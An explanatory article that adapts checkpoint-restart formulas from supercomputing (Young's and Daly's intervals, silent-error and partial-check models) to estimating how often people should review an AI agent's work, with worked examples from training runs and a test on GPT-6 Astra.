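# How often to review an AI agent's work: optimal intervals by analogy with checkpoint-restart computing

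## How computers decide when to save their work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, changes them, runs the tests and changes them again, perhaps several hundred times, before it returns anything. The person who set the task can check its work along the way. Each check takes time, and often nothing is wrong. But if the agent makes a mistake in the first hour and nobody checks until the eighth, seven hours of work are based on that mistake and most of it has to be discarded. The best interval between checks minimizes the total of the person's wasted effort and the agent's.

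Engineers who run large computers face a similar problem. A calculation may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and eventually a part breaks, the program stops, and everything in the machine's memory is lost. To be able to restart, the program periodically pauses to save a copy of its state to disk, which also takes time. A formula for how often to save has existed since 1974 and is still in use. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in the training of language models, uses it to set the save intervals of rival systems. Whether the formula also applies to people reviewing agents depends on its assumptions, so the derivation comes before the discussion of human reviewers.

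The question becomes more pressing as agents run for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and some multi-agent systems already ran by themselves for hours. Approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, and people had some part in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a default setting in which an automated check decides whether to approve each action. People who no longer approve each step still have to decide when to stop the agent and review its work.

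### Saves, reviews and rollbacks

A save, which computing calls a checkpoint, is a stored copy of the state of the work that one can return to. In a review, a person inspects the work done since the last accepted point and accepts or rejects it. Rejection leads to a rollback, in which the agent returns to an earlier save and discards what it did since. Saving adds almost no overhead for a coding agent, because version-control software already keeps old copies of the files, but the reviewer's attention is scarce. In the comparison with computing, a review therefore corresponds to a save, and an agent's error corresponds to a crash.

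| Quantity | On a supercomputer | In the review of an agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Interval, k | Computing time between two saves | Work between two reviews, in steps or hours |
| Mean work between errors, M | Average running time between crashes | Average work before the agent makes an error; about 1/e steps if each step has a small error probability e |
| Fixed cost, c | Time to write one save | What a review costs however little there is to read |
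| Reading cost, r | None: the size of a save does not depend on the time since the last one | What each further unit of work adds to the cost of the review |
| Redo cost, w | Machine time for one unit of work | What it costs the agent to do one unit of work, the first time or again |
| Restart time, R | Time to replace the broken part and load the last save | Time to explain the rejection and set the agent going again |
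| Recall, q | 1: nobody overlooks a crash | The share of the errors present that the reviewer catches |

Overhead, or waste, means all cost beyond that of doing the work once without errors or reviews.

Reading time has no counterpart in computing, but it weakens the comparison less than recall does. Reviewing k units of work takes time c + rk, or c/k + r per unit. Because r is the same at every interval, it adds to the total review time but leaves the best interval roughly unchanged. This is only approximate because someone also has to read the redone work.

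### Young's formula

In the early 1970s, computing centres chose their save intervals by rule of thumb. Young found no substantial justification for these rules in his 1974 paper, *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, and derived an approximately optimal interval using an integral and an infinite series. *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, reaches the same result with a shorter derivation.

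Suppose a program saves after every k hours of work and each save takes c hours. Saving then costs c/k per hour of work: a 5-minute save after every 100 minutes costs 5%. Crashes come once every M hours on average, so each hour of work brings 1/M of a crash. A crash destroys whatever the program computed since the last save. It may strike just after a save, when there is little to lose, or just before the next, when there is nearly a whole interval to lose. On average it costs half an interval, k/2. Lost work therefore comes to k/(2M) per hour, and the two kinds of waste add up:

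waste = c/k + k/(2M)

The first term shrinks as the interval grows and the second rises. At the minimum the slope is zero:

−c/k² + 1/(2M) = 0, so k² = 2cM, and k = √(2cM)

At this k, each of the two terms equals √(c/(2M)), so the total is √(2c/M). A machine is therefore saving too often if, according to its logs, it spends more hours saving than recomputing lost work, and too rarely if it spends fewer.

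The best interval between saves grows with the square root of the average time between crashes. A machine that crashes a quarter as often should therefore save half as often, and it wastes half as much time. If the same rule held for agents, a model with a hundredth of its predecessor's error rate would still need to be reviewed a tenth as often.

Young tried his result on an IBM 360/50 that ran two programs at a time for 144 hours a week. It had 19.5 errors a week, which he calculated as 14.72 hours between failures. A save took 15 seconds, so the best interval was 21 minutes, with an estimated waste of about 2.4%. His list of failures is relevant to reviewing AI agents because it includes operator errors, programming errors and bad data as well as broken hardware. Half a century later, Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* applied the waste formula to Meta's training of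 Llama 3.1 405B, a language model, on 16,384 GPUs (the processors used for AI training). The run had 419 failures in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. With a save of 2.5 seconds, the best interval is about 4 minutes and the estimated loss is about 2.1%, close to Young's figure.

The sum counts all losses in machine time. If a review and an hour of redone work have different prices, the second term is multiplied by w, the cost of an hour of redone work, and the best interval becomes √(2cM/w).

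### Daly's correction

Young's square root is an approximation for the case where both the interval and the save are short compared with M. When crashes are frequent, the program may crash more than once before it completes a single interval, or crash while saving or restarting. The average crash also comes less than halfway through the interval, since few attempts survive into the second half. Daly (2006) accounted for all of this in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*.

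His algebra is long, but one can get to the answer by counting crashes, much as Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, do. If crashes strike at a constant rate, the chance of getting through one interval and its save without a crash is exp(−(k + c)/M), where exp is the exponential function. The program therefore needs exp((k + c)/M) attempts on average, and all but the last of them end in a crash. So each completed interval costs exp((k + c)/M) − 1 crashes. For every crash the machine has run for M on average. It then has to restart, which takes R if all goes well and M·(exp(R/M) − 1) on average once one allows for crashes during the restart itself. Added together, each crash stands for M·exp(R/M) of elapsed time. The total time per unit of useful work is the time per crash multiplied by the number of crashes per unit:

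total time = M · exp(R/M) · (exp((k + c)/M) − 1) / k

Restart time appears only in the factor exp(R/M), which does not contain k. It multiplies the total time by the same amount at every interval, so it cannot change which interval is best. The interval determines how many crashes occur before the job finishes, and the restart time affects how much time each crash adds. The job therefore finishes soonest at the interval with the fewest crashes, however long each restart takes. Daly's first-order formula had M + R under the square root instead of M, but the R drops out in the fuller model. Similarly, a tedious handover after each rejection would make each error take longer to fix, but it would not be a reason to review an agent's work less often.

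*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) reaches a somewhat different result, in which the best interval again depends on the restart time. The paper maximises availability, the share of all time that goes into useful work. With an hour between failures, a 30-second save and a 16-minute restart, the best interval moves from 7.74 to 9.23 minutes. Like Daly's first-order version, the formula treats the restart as a fixed delay during which nothing can fail, and it has the same M + R under the square root. The difference is small enough to ignore, as the next part of the argument shows.

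Setting the slope of the total time to zero gives the condition (1 − k/M)·exp((k + c)/M) = 1. Young had reached the same condition on the way to his square root and then simplified it. Daly kept more of it:

k = √(2cM) · [1 + (1/3)·√(c/(2M)) + (1/9)·(c/(2M))] − c, if c is less than 2M; otherwise k = M

This formula gives a total time within 0.2% of the best possible. A simpler version, √(2cM) − c, stays within 5% as long as the save takes less than half of M. The second branch of the formula means that the interval should not exceed the mean time between crashes, however long a save takes.

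Daly checked the model against simulated runs of a job with 500 hours of useful work, a 5-minute save and a 10-minute restart, varying only M. The intervals in the third column of the table below are his; the others follow from the formulas above. The overheads exclude restarts.

| M | √(2cM) | Daly's interval | Overhead by the simple formula | Overhead by Daly's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 120 min | 117 min | 8.3% | 8.8% |
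| 6 hours | 60 min | 57 min | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| 15 minutes | 12.2 min | 9.1 min | 82% | 157% |

In the first two rows, the simple formula's interval is off by three minutes, too little to matter. In the third, its interval of 12.2 minutes is a third longer than the fuller model's 9.1, but using it would delay the finish by less than 3%. The square-root formula therefore works surprisingly well for choosing an interval, but it badly underestimates the overhead in the third row, giving 82% of the useful work where the fuller model gives 157%. Restarts then nearly double the total, so the 500-hour job takes about 2,500 hours. Daly's first-order version, which includes the restart time under the root, is even less accurate. It gives an interval of 15.8 minutes, which is longer than the machine usually runs before failing.

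The third row is close to current practice at the largest scale. *PHOENIX* (2026), another paper on training that survives failures, cites a system of about 100,000 GPUs with a failure roughly every 18 minutes and about 10 minutes of recovery after each. An agent that errs every few steps, under a reviewer whose time costs as much as those steps, would be in a similar situation. Most of the budget then goes to overhead, which matters more than the exact interval.

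### How much a wrong interval costs

Nobody knows M or c exactly, least of all for a new agent on a new kind of task, so it matters how much a wrong interval costs. Suppose the interval is x times the best one. The saving term c/k is then 1/x times what it was at the optimum, and the lost-work term is x times what it was. The two were equal there, so the total waste goes up by the factor

(x + 1/x)/2

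An interval 1.4 times the optimal length raises the waste by 6%. Doubling the optimal length raises it by 25%, tripling it by 67%, and multiplying it by five by 160%. An interval that is too short by the same factor raises the waste by the same amount. The disagreement over restart times, 7.74 against 9.23 minutes, changes the waste by less than 2%. These are percentages of the waste, which is usually a small part of the total running time. For example, if the lowest possible overhead is 2%, doubling the interval makes it 2.5%.

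Mistakes in the inputs matter even less, because the formula takes the square root of those inputs. Someone who thinks M is twice its true value will pick an interval 1.41 times too long and waste 6% more time. El-Sayed and Schroeder found a similar effect in *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice* when they replayed failure logs from real machines. Overestimating or underestimating M by a factor of two increased waste by 5 to 10%. The logs covered 23,600 node failures on 20 systems at Los Alamos over nearly a decade. For each system, they compared Young's interval with the best fixed interval, which they found by trying the whole range, and they repeated this for save times from 20 seconds to an hour. In most cases, the time wasted under Young's rule was within 2% of the optimum. More elaborate methods did almost no better. Practitioners had told them that many sites simply saved once an hour.

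Graziani and colleagues did a similar calculation for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A job on 2,000 of its nodes crashes about every 25 hours on average and takes a little over a minute to save, so it should save about once an hour. Saving every 12 minutes, or every 5 hours, would lower the machine's efficiency by about 5%. The simple rule gives a similar result, with the job's overhead rising from 3.9% to 10%. They also calculated that if no job saved before it ended, efficiency over a year's mix of 331,640 jobs would drop from 95.7% to 91.4%. The drop is small, presumably because most jobs finish before anything breaks. A task that is short compared with M hardly needs saves, and by the same logic a short enough task for a good enough agent hardly needs a review before the end.

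Intervals that are too long or too short by the same factor add similar overhead only when crashes are rare. In Daly's 15-minute case, the full formula gives an overhead of 157% at the best interval, 249% at a third of that interval and 322% at three times it. When errors are frequent and M is a guess, it is safer to err towards a shorter interval.

### A training run that saved too rarely

The interval between saves can drift when people have other things to worry about. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a recent case, the training of Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters, on a cluster of 504 GPUs in the second half of 2025. Lablup, which supplied the scheduling software, counted 23 abnormal ends in 1,294 hours of training, so M was 56.2 hours. The interval drifted as the training moved through three phases with longer and longer texts. The table gives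 Lablup's figures, with the ratios and the first two minimum overheads calculated from them.

| Phase, by length of text | Save | Interval used | Best interval | Ratio x | Overhead | Minimum overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 18 s | 133.5 min | 44.9 min | 3.0 | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| 32K tokens | 31.7 s | 199 min | 59.7 min | 3.3 | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| 100K tokens | 30 s | 81.5 min | 58.1 min | 1.4 | 1.82% | 1.72% |

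In the first phase, where the run spent most of its time, the team saved a third as often as was optimal, which added less than one percentage point of overhead. In the last phase, an interval 1.4 times the optimum added a tenth of a point. Both results agree with (x + 1/x)/2, but that was almost guaranteed because Lablup calculated the overheads from the waste formula instead of measuring them. The save times are also estimates, based on network traffic sampled every 30 seconds.

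Lablup measured the work lost at each of the 23 abnormal ends, and the average was 0.98 hours. Half of the usual 133.5-minute interval is 1.11 hours, so the assumption that a failure loses half an interval on average, which looks like the least rigorous step in the derivation, is about right here. In total the run lost 22.6 hours, or 1.7% of its training time, compared with the 1.98% the formula gives for the first phase. The individual losses fit the model much less well. Some ends were operators stopping the run shortly after a save, losing three to six minutes, and others were real failures that lost two or three hours. With only 23 events of such different kinds, the close match in the average may be partly luck.

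Recovering from a failure also took longer than redoing the lost work. Loading the last save and the training data took 33 minutes on average at each start. When people had to restart the run by hand, the median pause was 3.3 hours, more than three times the work lost in a typical failure. In the four cases where automatic restarts worked, the median was 1.9 hours. By Daly's argument, recovery time doesn't affect how often to save, but speeding up recovery would have done more to finish the model sooner than changing the interval.

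### Four assumptions behind the formula

The results so far come from computing and rest on four assumptions about errors. Computers only approximately satisfy some of these, and an AI agent under human review may violate all four.

Young explicitly assumed that the operator sees a failure at essentially the moment it happens. Saxena and colleagues point out that later work usually leaves this assumption implicit, and they show how dropping it changes the result. If a fault takes longer to detect than the planned interval, the best interval rises to slightly more than the detection delay, and several saves must be kept because the latest may already contain the fault. Unlike a crash, an agent's error often goes unnoticed until someone or something checks, which makes it a silent error. For example, the code runs and the report reads well, but there is a wrong assumption on page two. An error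 anywhere in the interval then ruins the whole interval, instead of half of it on average. This removes the 2 under the square root in Young's formula, as in the rule k = √(cM), which *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives for agents.

If errors occur at a constant rate, a program that has run for ten hours is as likely to crash in the next minute as one that has just started. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues explain that equal intervals are then provably the best schedule. Real hardware tends to fail more in its early life, and if the rate falls over time, the intervals should grow. With agents, the rate also differs from one run to the next. *Cadence* (2026) tested an automated monitor, a language model that read a coding agent's recent steps and added advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Among runs that were going badly, the share of solved tasks fell from 23.87% with advice every 3 steps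 to 14.19% with advice every 15. Among runs that were going well, it stayed at 88.28% or higher at every interval. Advice differs from rejection and rollback, so these percentages can't be converted into a value of M, but they suggest that a single M for an agent averages over runs that need quite different treatment.

Young's formula assumes that errors are independent, so that one crash makes the next neither more nor less likely, but Young did not believe this himself. Failures cluster, he wrote, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't." On some of the Los Alamos machines, a failure was 3.7 times as likely in the week after a network failure as in an average week. Young's interval still came out near the optimum, so the formula tolerates a fair amount of clustering. A cause that survives the rollback is a harder case. One chain of automatic restarts in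 Lablup's cluster failed 30 times in a row after 25 hours of good training, because nobody had removed the underlying fault. Similarly, an agent that has misread its instructions may repeat its mistake if it gets them back unchanged. If it does, M, the mean time between errors, describes neither attempt.

Young assumed that the cost of computing is proportional to machine time, so an error in his model wastes only time. This fits supercomputers, where a rollback restores everything except the lost hours. Most of what agents do is also reversible in this sense. Anthropic had its own model classify about a million agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. The share of tasks that include such an action is larger, since at the average rate a task of 250 actions contains two. Most of these actions will be correct, but when one is wrong,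 k/(2M) no longer measures the expected loss correctly, because the damage does not depend on how much work the agent has done since the last review.

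## Errors that stay hidden until someone checks

A faulty processor may return a wrong number without signaling an error, and the program keeps running as if the number were right. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues list cosmic radiation and overheating among its causes. Hardware protection catches only some of these errors. Error-correcting codes protect the main memory, but they would slow down the small, fast memories next to the processor, so those usually have weaker protection.

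*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated such errors could affect its training runs every one to two weeks. The damage may show up later as a sudden jump in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, or it may never show up and leave a slightly worse model. Xia and colleagues corrupted calculations in two small language models to see which faults did the most harm. Faults in several parts of the model made the loss jump, but later training steps mostly repaired the damage. The most lasting damage came from faults in the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, even though those faults barely changed the loss at the time.

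An agent's mistake is usually closer to silent corruption than to a crash. *DeFA* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' failures, gives an example in which several agents answer a question about films. One agent compared two rankings incorrectly at step 16, and the work continued until step 19 returned the wrong count. The gap can be much longer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or even hundreds of steps that fail because of one early decision. Some errors do resemble crashes, such as a command that fails with an error message, but the agent usually sees those itself.

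### The formula for silent errors

Suppose a program works for k hours and then checks its results. It saves them if they are right and returns to the previous save if they are wrong. Let c now be the total time for the check and the save. Together they add c/k hours to each hour of work, as before, and errors still occur once every M hours on average.

The lost work is different. The program keeps running until the check, which then rejects the whole interval, so each silent error costs k instead of k/2:

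waste = c/k + k/M

Setting the slope to zero gives

−c/k² + 1/M = 0, so k = √(cM)

Each of the two terms then equals √(c/M), so the total waste is 2√(c/M). Compared with Young's result for crashes, the best interval is shorter by a factor of √2, and the waste is larger by the same factor.

The table compares the two, assuming that a check and save together take 5 minutes and that an error occurs every 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. In the crash column, the save alone takes 5 minutes.

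| | Crashes | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 100 min | 71 min |
| Cost of checking and saving | 5% | 7.1% |
| Lost work | 5% | 7.1% |
| Total waste | 10% | 14.1% |

Mistakenly using the 100-minute interval for silent errors would raise the waste only from 14.1% to 15%. The choice of formula matters more when setting the budget than when scheduling reviews.

Many systems have both kinds of error. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, in *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, derive an interval for the mixture:

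k = √(c / (1/(2M₁) + 1/M₂))

Here M₁ is the mean work between crashes and M₂ the mean work between silent errors. If half the errors in the example are silent, the best interval is 82 minutes and the waste is 12.2%.

For a person reviewing an agent, the prices of the two kinds of time differ. After a rejection, the agent redoes k units of work at a cost of w each, and the reviewer has to read k units again at a cost of r each. The best interval becomes

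k = √(cM/(w + r))

The second reading affects the choice of interval, unlike the first, because its amount depends on how much work each rejection discards. If the agent's work is cheap and the reviewer's reading is expensive, r may matter more than w.

Like Young's formula, this one assumes that the interval is short compared with M. If errors are frequent, one can count attempts as in Daly's model. The agent needs exp(k/M) of them on average to get through an interval, and each costs k + c when saving is free. This gives

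total time = exp(k/M) · (1 + c/k), with the minimum at k = (√(c² + 4cM) − c)/2

With a 15-minute check and an error every hour, the simple formula gives an interval of 30 minutes and a waste of 100%. The fuller formula gives 23 minutes and 142%. Under the fuller formula, a 30-minute interval raises the waste only to 147%, so the simple formula still gives a good interval, as it did for crashes.

### Saves that contain the error

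If a program saves its work without checking it, the save may contain an error, and returning to that save brings the error back. The program could keep several old saves, but without a check nobody knows which are good.

The usual solution in computing is to check the work immediately before every save. Cavelan, Li and colleagues describe this protocol in *When Amdahl Meets Young/Daly*. If the check finds nothing wrong, the program can safely store its state. If it finds an error, the program returns to the last save, which also passed a check. Provided the check catches every error, the program needs to keep only one old save. The formula √(cM) is based on this procedure.

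Keeping several saves works if errors eventually become visible by themselves. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) studied a program whose errors appear after a random delay. If the program keeps every save and someone can tell when the error occurred, the best interval is still Young's √(2cM), however long the average delay. This is because the delay, like restart time, adds the same lost time to each error whatever the interval. In Saxena and colleagues' model, by contrast, long delays make the best interval longer.

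Limited storage also favours longer intervals. Aupy and colleagues calculated the risk of ending up with no good save in a ten-day run with an error every 8.8 hours, an average delay of about 18 minutes before detection, and room for only three saves. When a save took 10 minutes, the best interval was about 100 minutes and the risk was about 1 in 2,600. When a save took 1 minute, the best interval fell to under 35 minutes. Three saves then covered less than two hours of work, and the risk rose to 1 in 2. Lengthening the interval to 111 minutes cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 but raised the waste from 9.55% to 15%.

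A coding agent rarely has this storage problem, but its user still has to find out which saved versions are good. Human reviewers miss some errors, so it makes sense to keep older saves even after a reviewer has accepted a newer one.

### Different numbers of saves and checks

If checks are much quicker than saves, a program can check several times between saves and discover errors sooner. Let v be the time a check takes and s the time a save takes, so that c = s + v. With three equally spaced checks, an error in the first third of the interval wastes a third of the interval, an error in the middle third wastes two thirds, and an error in the last third wastes all of it. The average loss falls from the whole interval to two thirds. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues show that the two extra checks are worthwhile if v is no more than a third of s.

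If saving takes much less time than checking, the program can instead save several times between checks. When a check fails, the program looks for the last good save and redoes only what came after it.

Dongarra, Herault and Robert, in *Fault tolerance techniques for high-performance computing*, derived the best ratio of saves to checks, which is √(v/s), with both equally spaced. If a save costs 9 minutes and a check costs 4, the best pattern has two saves for every three checks. The benefit is small, though: by their formulas, this pattern wastes only 2% less than one with equal numbers. When errors are rare, the waste at the best ratio works out as

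waste = √(2s/M) + √(2v/M)

This waste is the sum of what Young's formula would give for the saves alone and for the checks alone. In this model, changing the ratio of saves to checks can lower the waste by at most about 29% compared with equal numbers of each, and it does so when one of the two costs is close to zero.

Agents are close to this extreme, since a save takes so much less time than a review. Git, the most common version-control program, saves files but not the state of running programs, so after a rollback those programs may no longer match the files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves both together. A save takes 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the language model anyway, and a rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. By the paper's comparison, a Git save takes between 0.1 and 1 second, which is also negligible next to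 a review. For DeltaBox and a 5-minute review, the ratio √(v/s) is about 166 saves per review. In practice, the agent can save after every step.

So the scheme with many saves per review fits agents best, but its advantage depends on how long it takes to find the last good save. In one of Aupy and colleagues' examples, a save took 6 seconds and a check took 100. The best pattern had only three saves per check and was little better than checking every save. After a failed check, their program went back through the unchecked saves one at a time, and each needed another 100-second check.

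### Finding the first bad step by halving

Reviewers can find where an error began faster by starting in the middle of the saves. Suppose the agent has made 16 saves since the last accepted point, and the reviewer finds an error in the latest one. The reviewer checks save 8. If it is good, the error came later, so the reviewer checks save 12 next. If it is bad, the error began there or earlier, so the reviewer checks save 4. Halving the range this way finds the first bad save in four checks, while going back one save at a time takes 8.4 on average. With 128 saves, halving takes seven checks.

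The agent then restarts from the last good save and loses only the work done after it, which is a little over half an interval on average. The table shows the results for the earlier example, where a review takes 5 minutes and an error occurs every 1,000 minutes, if saving takes no time and each look takes as long as a review.

| After a failed review | Interval | Total waste |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the whole interval | 71 min | 14.1% |
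| Go back one save at a time, 16 saves | 100 min | 14.5% |
| Search by halving, 16 saves | 100 min | 12.3% |

Searching one save at a time takes as much time as it gains. Repeatedly halving the range of saves gains about two percentage points, but only if the reviewer's time and the agent's time cost the same. In this example, each such search takes 20 minutes of the reviewer's time and spares the agent 47 minutes of work. If a minute of the reviewer's time costs ten times as much as a minute of the agent's, it is cheaper to let the agent redo the whole interval.

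The search is faster once the reviewer knows what the error looks like, because each check can be much shorter than a full review. Often the reviewer can write a test for the error and let a computer do the search, for example with Git's bisect command. Finding the first bad step may also help the reviewer understand why the agent went wrong and correct the instructions before the agent repeats the mistake.

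Halving works only if every save after the error is visibly bad. An agent can make several mistakes in one run, some of them harmless. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84.3 hours finding it in 184 failed runs, about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their answers. The assumed 5 minutes per look may be too low for someone who has to work from a log.

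Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, search the logs for the mistake by halving. At each stage, the model read the log and picked the half to search next. Without the right answer to the task, it found the exact step in 16.6% of the runs of up to 10 steps, compared with 19.1% for random guessing. On a set of runs of up to 130 steps, the figure was 6.9%, compared with 4.2% for guessing. This is harder than testing saved states, because the model had to judge from the text alone which half contained the mistake, and it couldn't recover from a wrong choice. *FALAT* (2026) also narrows the search in stages, but it follows how each step depends on earlier ones, and it was consistently more accurate than earlier methods on the same set of failures.

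If the reviewer isn't sure which step introduced the error, it is better to restart the agent from the earlier save. Restarting a few steps too early makes the agent repeat some good work, but restarting one step too late leaves the error in.

### Cheap checks that miss some errors

A complete check often takes a lot of resources. The only general way to check a computer program completely is to run it twice and compare the results, which takes half of the machine's capacity. Programmers therefore also use partial checks, which take few resources but catch only some errors. An agent's automated tests are partial checks. Benoit and colleagues place partial checks between complete ones and keep a complete check before every save.

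They rank partial checks by accuracy for cost. For a partial check with recall q and cost p, the score is

(q/(2 − q)) / (p/(v + s))

where v is the cost of a complete check. Suppose a set of tests takes 5 seconds and catches half of the errors, while a human review takes 5 minutes, catches everything, and saving is free. The tests score 20 and the review scores 1. Benoit and colleagues report that in computing the advantage can be a factor of 100.

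A simple calculation shows what this could mean for reviews. Suppose the tests run all the time at negligible cost and catch a share q of the errors immediately. An error that passes the tests once will probably pass the same tests again, so the others stay hidden until the review. Hidden errors then occur once every M/(1 − q) instead of once every M, and the best interval becomes

k = √(cM/(1 − q))

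If the tests catch three quarters of the errors, the person can review half as often, and the waste halves. In the running example, the interval rises from 71 to 141 minutes and the waste falls from 14.1% to 7.1%.

This treats all errors as equally harmful, but experiments by Xia and colleagues cast doubt on that. The faults that did the most lasting damage were also the hardest to detect by monitoring the loss or the size of the numbers. They therefore computed the vulnerable part twice and used lightweight monitoring for the other calculations that produce the model's predictions. Together with a separate safeguard for the calculations that update the model, this added 1.65 to 6.76% to the running time. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) uses a lightweight detector to find suspicious updates to the model, and repeats only the latest training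 step when it finds one. Similarly, tests could catch an agent's broken code while the reviewer concentrates on errors that no test can detect, such as a misread instruction.

Real detectors also raise false alarms. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues conclude that imperfect detectors are still worth using, although equal spacing is no longer optimal. Finding the best combination of detectors is NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast for large cases. Choosing the detectors with the best accuracy for the time they take to run works well in practice. All of these schemes still rely on a complete check at the end of each interval, and a human reviewer who misses errors doesn't provide one.

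### When the square root is wrong

In all of these formulas, the best interval grows with the square root of M. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe several cases in which it grows faster, with M^(2/3). One of them is voting. Three machines do the same work and compare results at the end of each interval. If at least two agree, all three continue from that result. They have to repeat the interval only if two or more of them made errors, and the chance of that is about 3(k/M)² when errors are rare and independent. The waste is then roughly

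waste = c/k + 3(k/M)², so k = (cM²/6)^(1/3)

If M becomes 100 times longer, this interval becomes 22 times longer, compared with only 10 times under the square-root rule. With a 5-minute comparison and an error every 1,000 minutes, the best interval is 94 minutes and the waste is 8%, but the work now needs three machines.

The same thing happens with crashes if a program redoes lost work at twice the normal speed. On average, the program loses half an interval to a crash and then repeats the interval in half the usual time, so the two together take no longer than an interval without a crash. Only the rarer cases with several crashes add to the total. Redoing work at double speed doesn't fully make up for a silent error, because the program has already run the whole interval before the check fails.

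Cavelan and colleagues found that the interval grows more slowly if the user also chooses the number of processors and the time needed to save doesn't depend on that number. The best interval and the best number of processors then both grow with the cube root of a single processor's mean time between errors. If each processor becomes eight times as reliable, the job should use twice as many of them, so the interval only doubles. The square-root rule still holds for the machine as a whole. The review interval for AI agents could also grow more slowly if a company responds to more reliable agents by putting more of them on the same job.

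An agent's work costs little compared with a review, which makes voting look attractive, but the M^(2/3) rule holds only if errors are independent. Three copies of the same model may all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, and the vote would then accept the error.

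## A checkpoint rule tested on GPT-6 Astra

The formulas so far apply to processors. Zhao, Guo and colleagues derived one for a language model in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* and tested the formula's forecasts on GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

The paper models a task as a chain of n steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The language model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. After every k steps, a perfect checker inspects the result, which takes the equivalent of c calls to the language model. If the result is wrong, the language model returns to the last accepted result and redoes all k steps.

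One attempt at k steps costs k + c calls, including the check. All k steps are right with probability (1 − e)^k, so the model needs (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. The chain contains n/k such blocks, which gives

total cost = (n/k) · (k + c) · (1 − e)^(−k)

Per step, this is (1 + c/k) · (1 − e)^(−k). The first factor falls as k grows, because each check covers more steps, and the second rises. The minimum is easiest to find from the logarithm, ln(1 + c/k) − k·ln(1 − e), which is lowest at the same k. With M = −1/ln(1 − e), setting its slope to zero gives

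1/M = c/(k(k + c)), so k² + ck = cM, and k = (√(c² + 4cM) − c)/2

This is the fuller formula for silent errors again, counted in steps. When errors are rare and c is small compared with M, c² and −c hardly matter, and the formula reduces to √(cM), or about √(c/e). An agent can't stop for a check after 3.6 steps, but Zhao and colleagues show that the best whole number is always the exact value rounded up or down.

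### Sixteen steps of arithmetic

The test task was a chain of 16 calculations. At each step, GPT-6 Astra multiplied a number by a given constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. On separate practice chains, it got 4.9% of the steps wrong. At that rate, it should have finished 44.8% of the test chains correctly without any checks, and it finished 51 out of 100 correctly.

Zhao and colleagues then added a program that checked the results perfectly, and calculated the total number of model calls, counting each check as 1, 4 or 16 calls. The table gives the totals for the whole chain, worked out from the formula with e = 0.0489, their more precise figure.

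| Price of a check | Check every step | Every 4 steps | Every 8 steps | Only after step 16 | Exact best interval | √(c/e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 33.6 | 24.4 | 26.9 | 37.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 calls | 84.1 | 39.1 | 35.8 | 44.6 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| 16 calls | 286.0 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 11.6 | 18.1 |

The figure of 24.4 calls follows from the success rate per step. The task has four blocks of four steps, and each attempt at a block takes 4 + 1 = 5 calls. The chance of getting all four steps right is 0.9511⁴, or 81.8%, so each block takes 1.222 attempts on average. The total is 4 × 5 × 1.222 = 24.4 calls. The measured total was 24.2 calls, with a 95% interval from 22.3 to 26.3.

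The intervals that required the fewest calls in the experiment were 4, 8 and 16 steps for the three levels of review overhead, as forecast. At the highest overhead, this agreement means little because intervals of 8 and 16 steps are almost tied. Two blocks of eight steps take 2 × 24 × 1.493 = 71.7 calls, and one block of sixteen takes 32 × 2.230 = 71.4. The difference is 0.4%, far too small for an experiment with a margin of error of about 8% to detect reliably. On a much longer chain, the exact optimum of 11.6 steps would save about 5% of the calls compared with either interval, but a 16-step chain can't be divided evenly into blocks of that length. Checking after steps 12 and 16 would take 75.5 calls, more than two equal blocks.

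The number of attempts per block is a more informative comparison because the overhead of a check does not affect it. For blocks of 1, 4 and 16 steps, the formula predicted 1.051, 1.222 and 2.230 attempts, and the measured values were 1.049, 1.208 and 2.083. The formula predicted how quickly the amount of repeated work grows with the interval, though its forecast for the longest blocks was about 7% too high.

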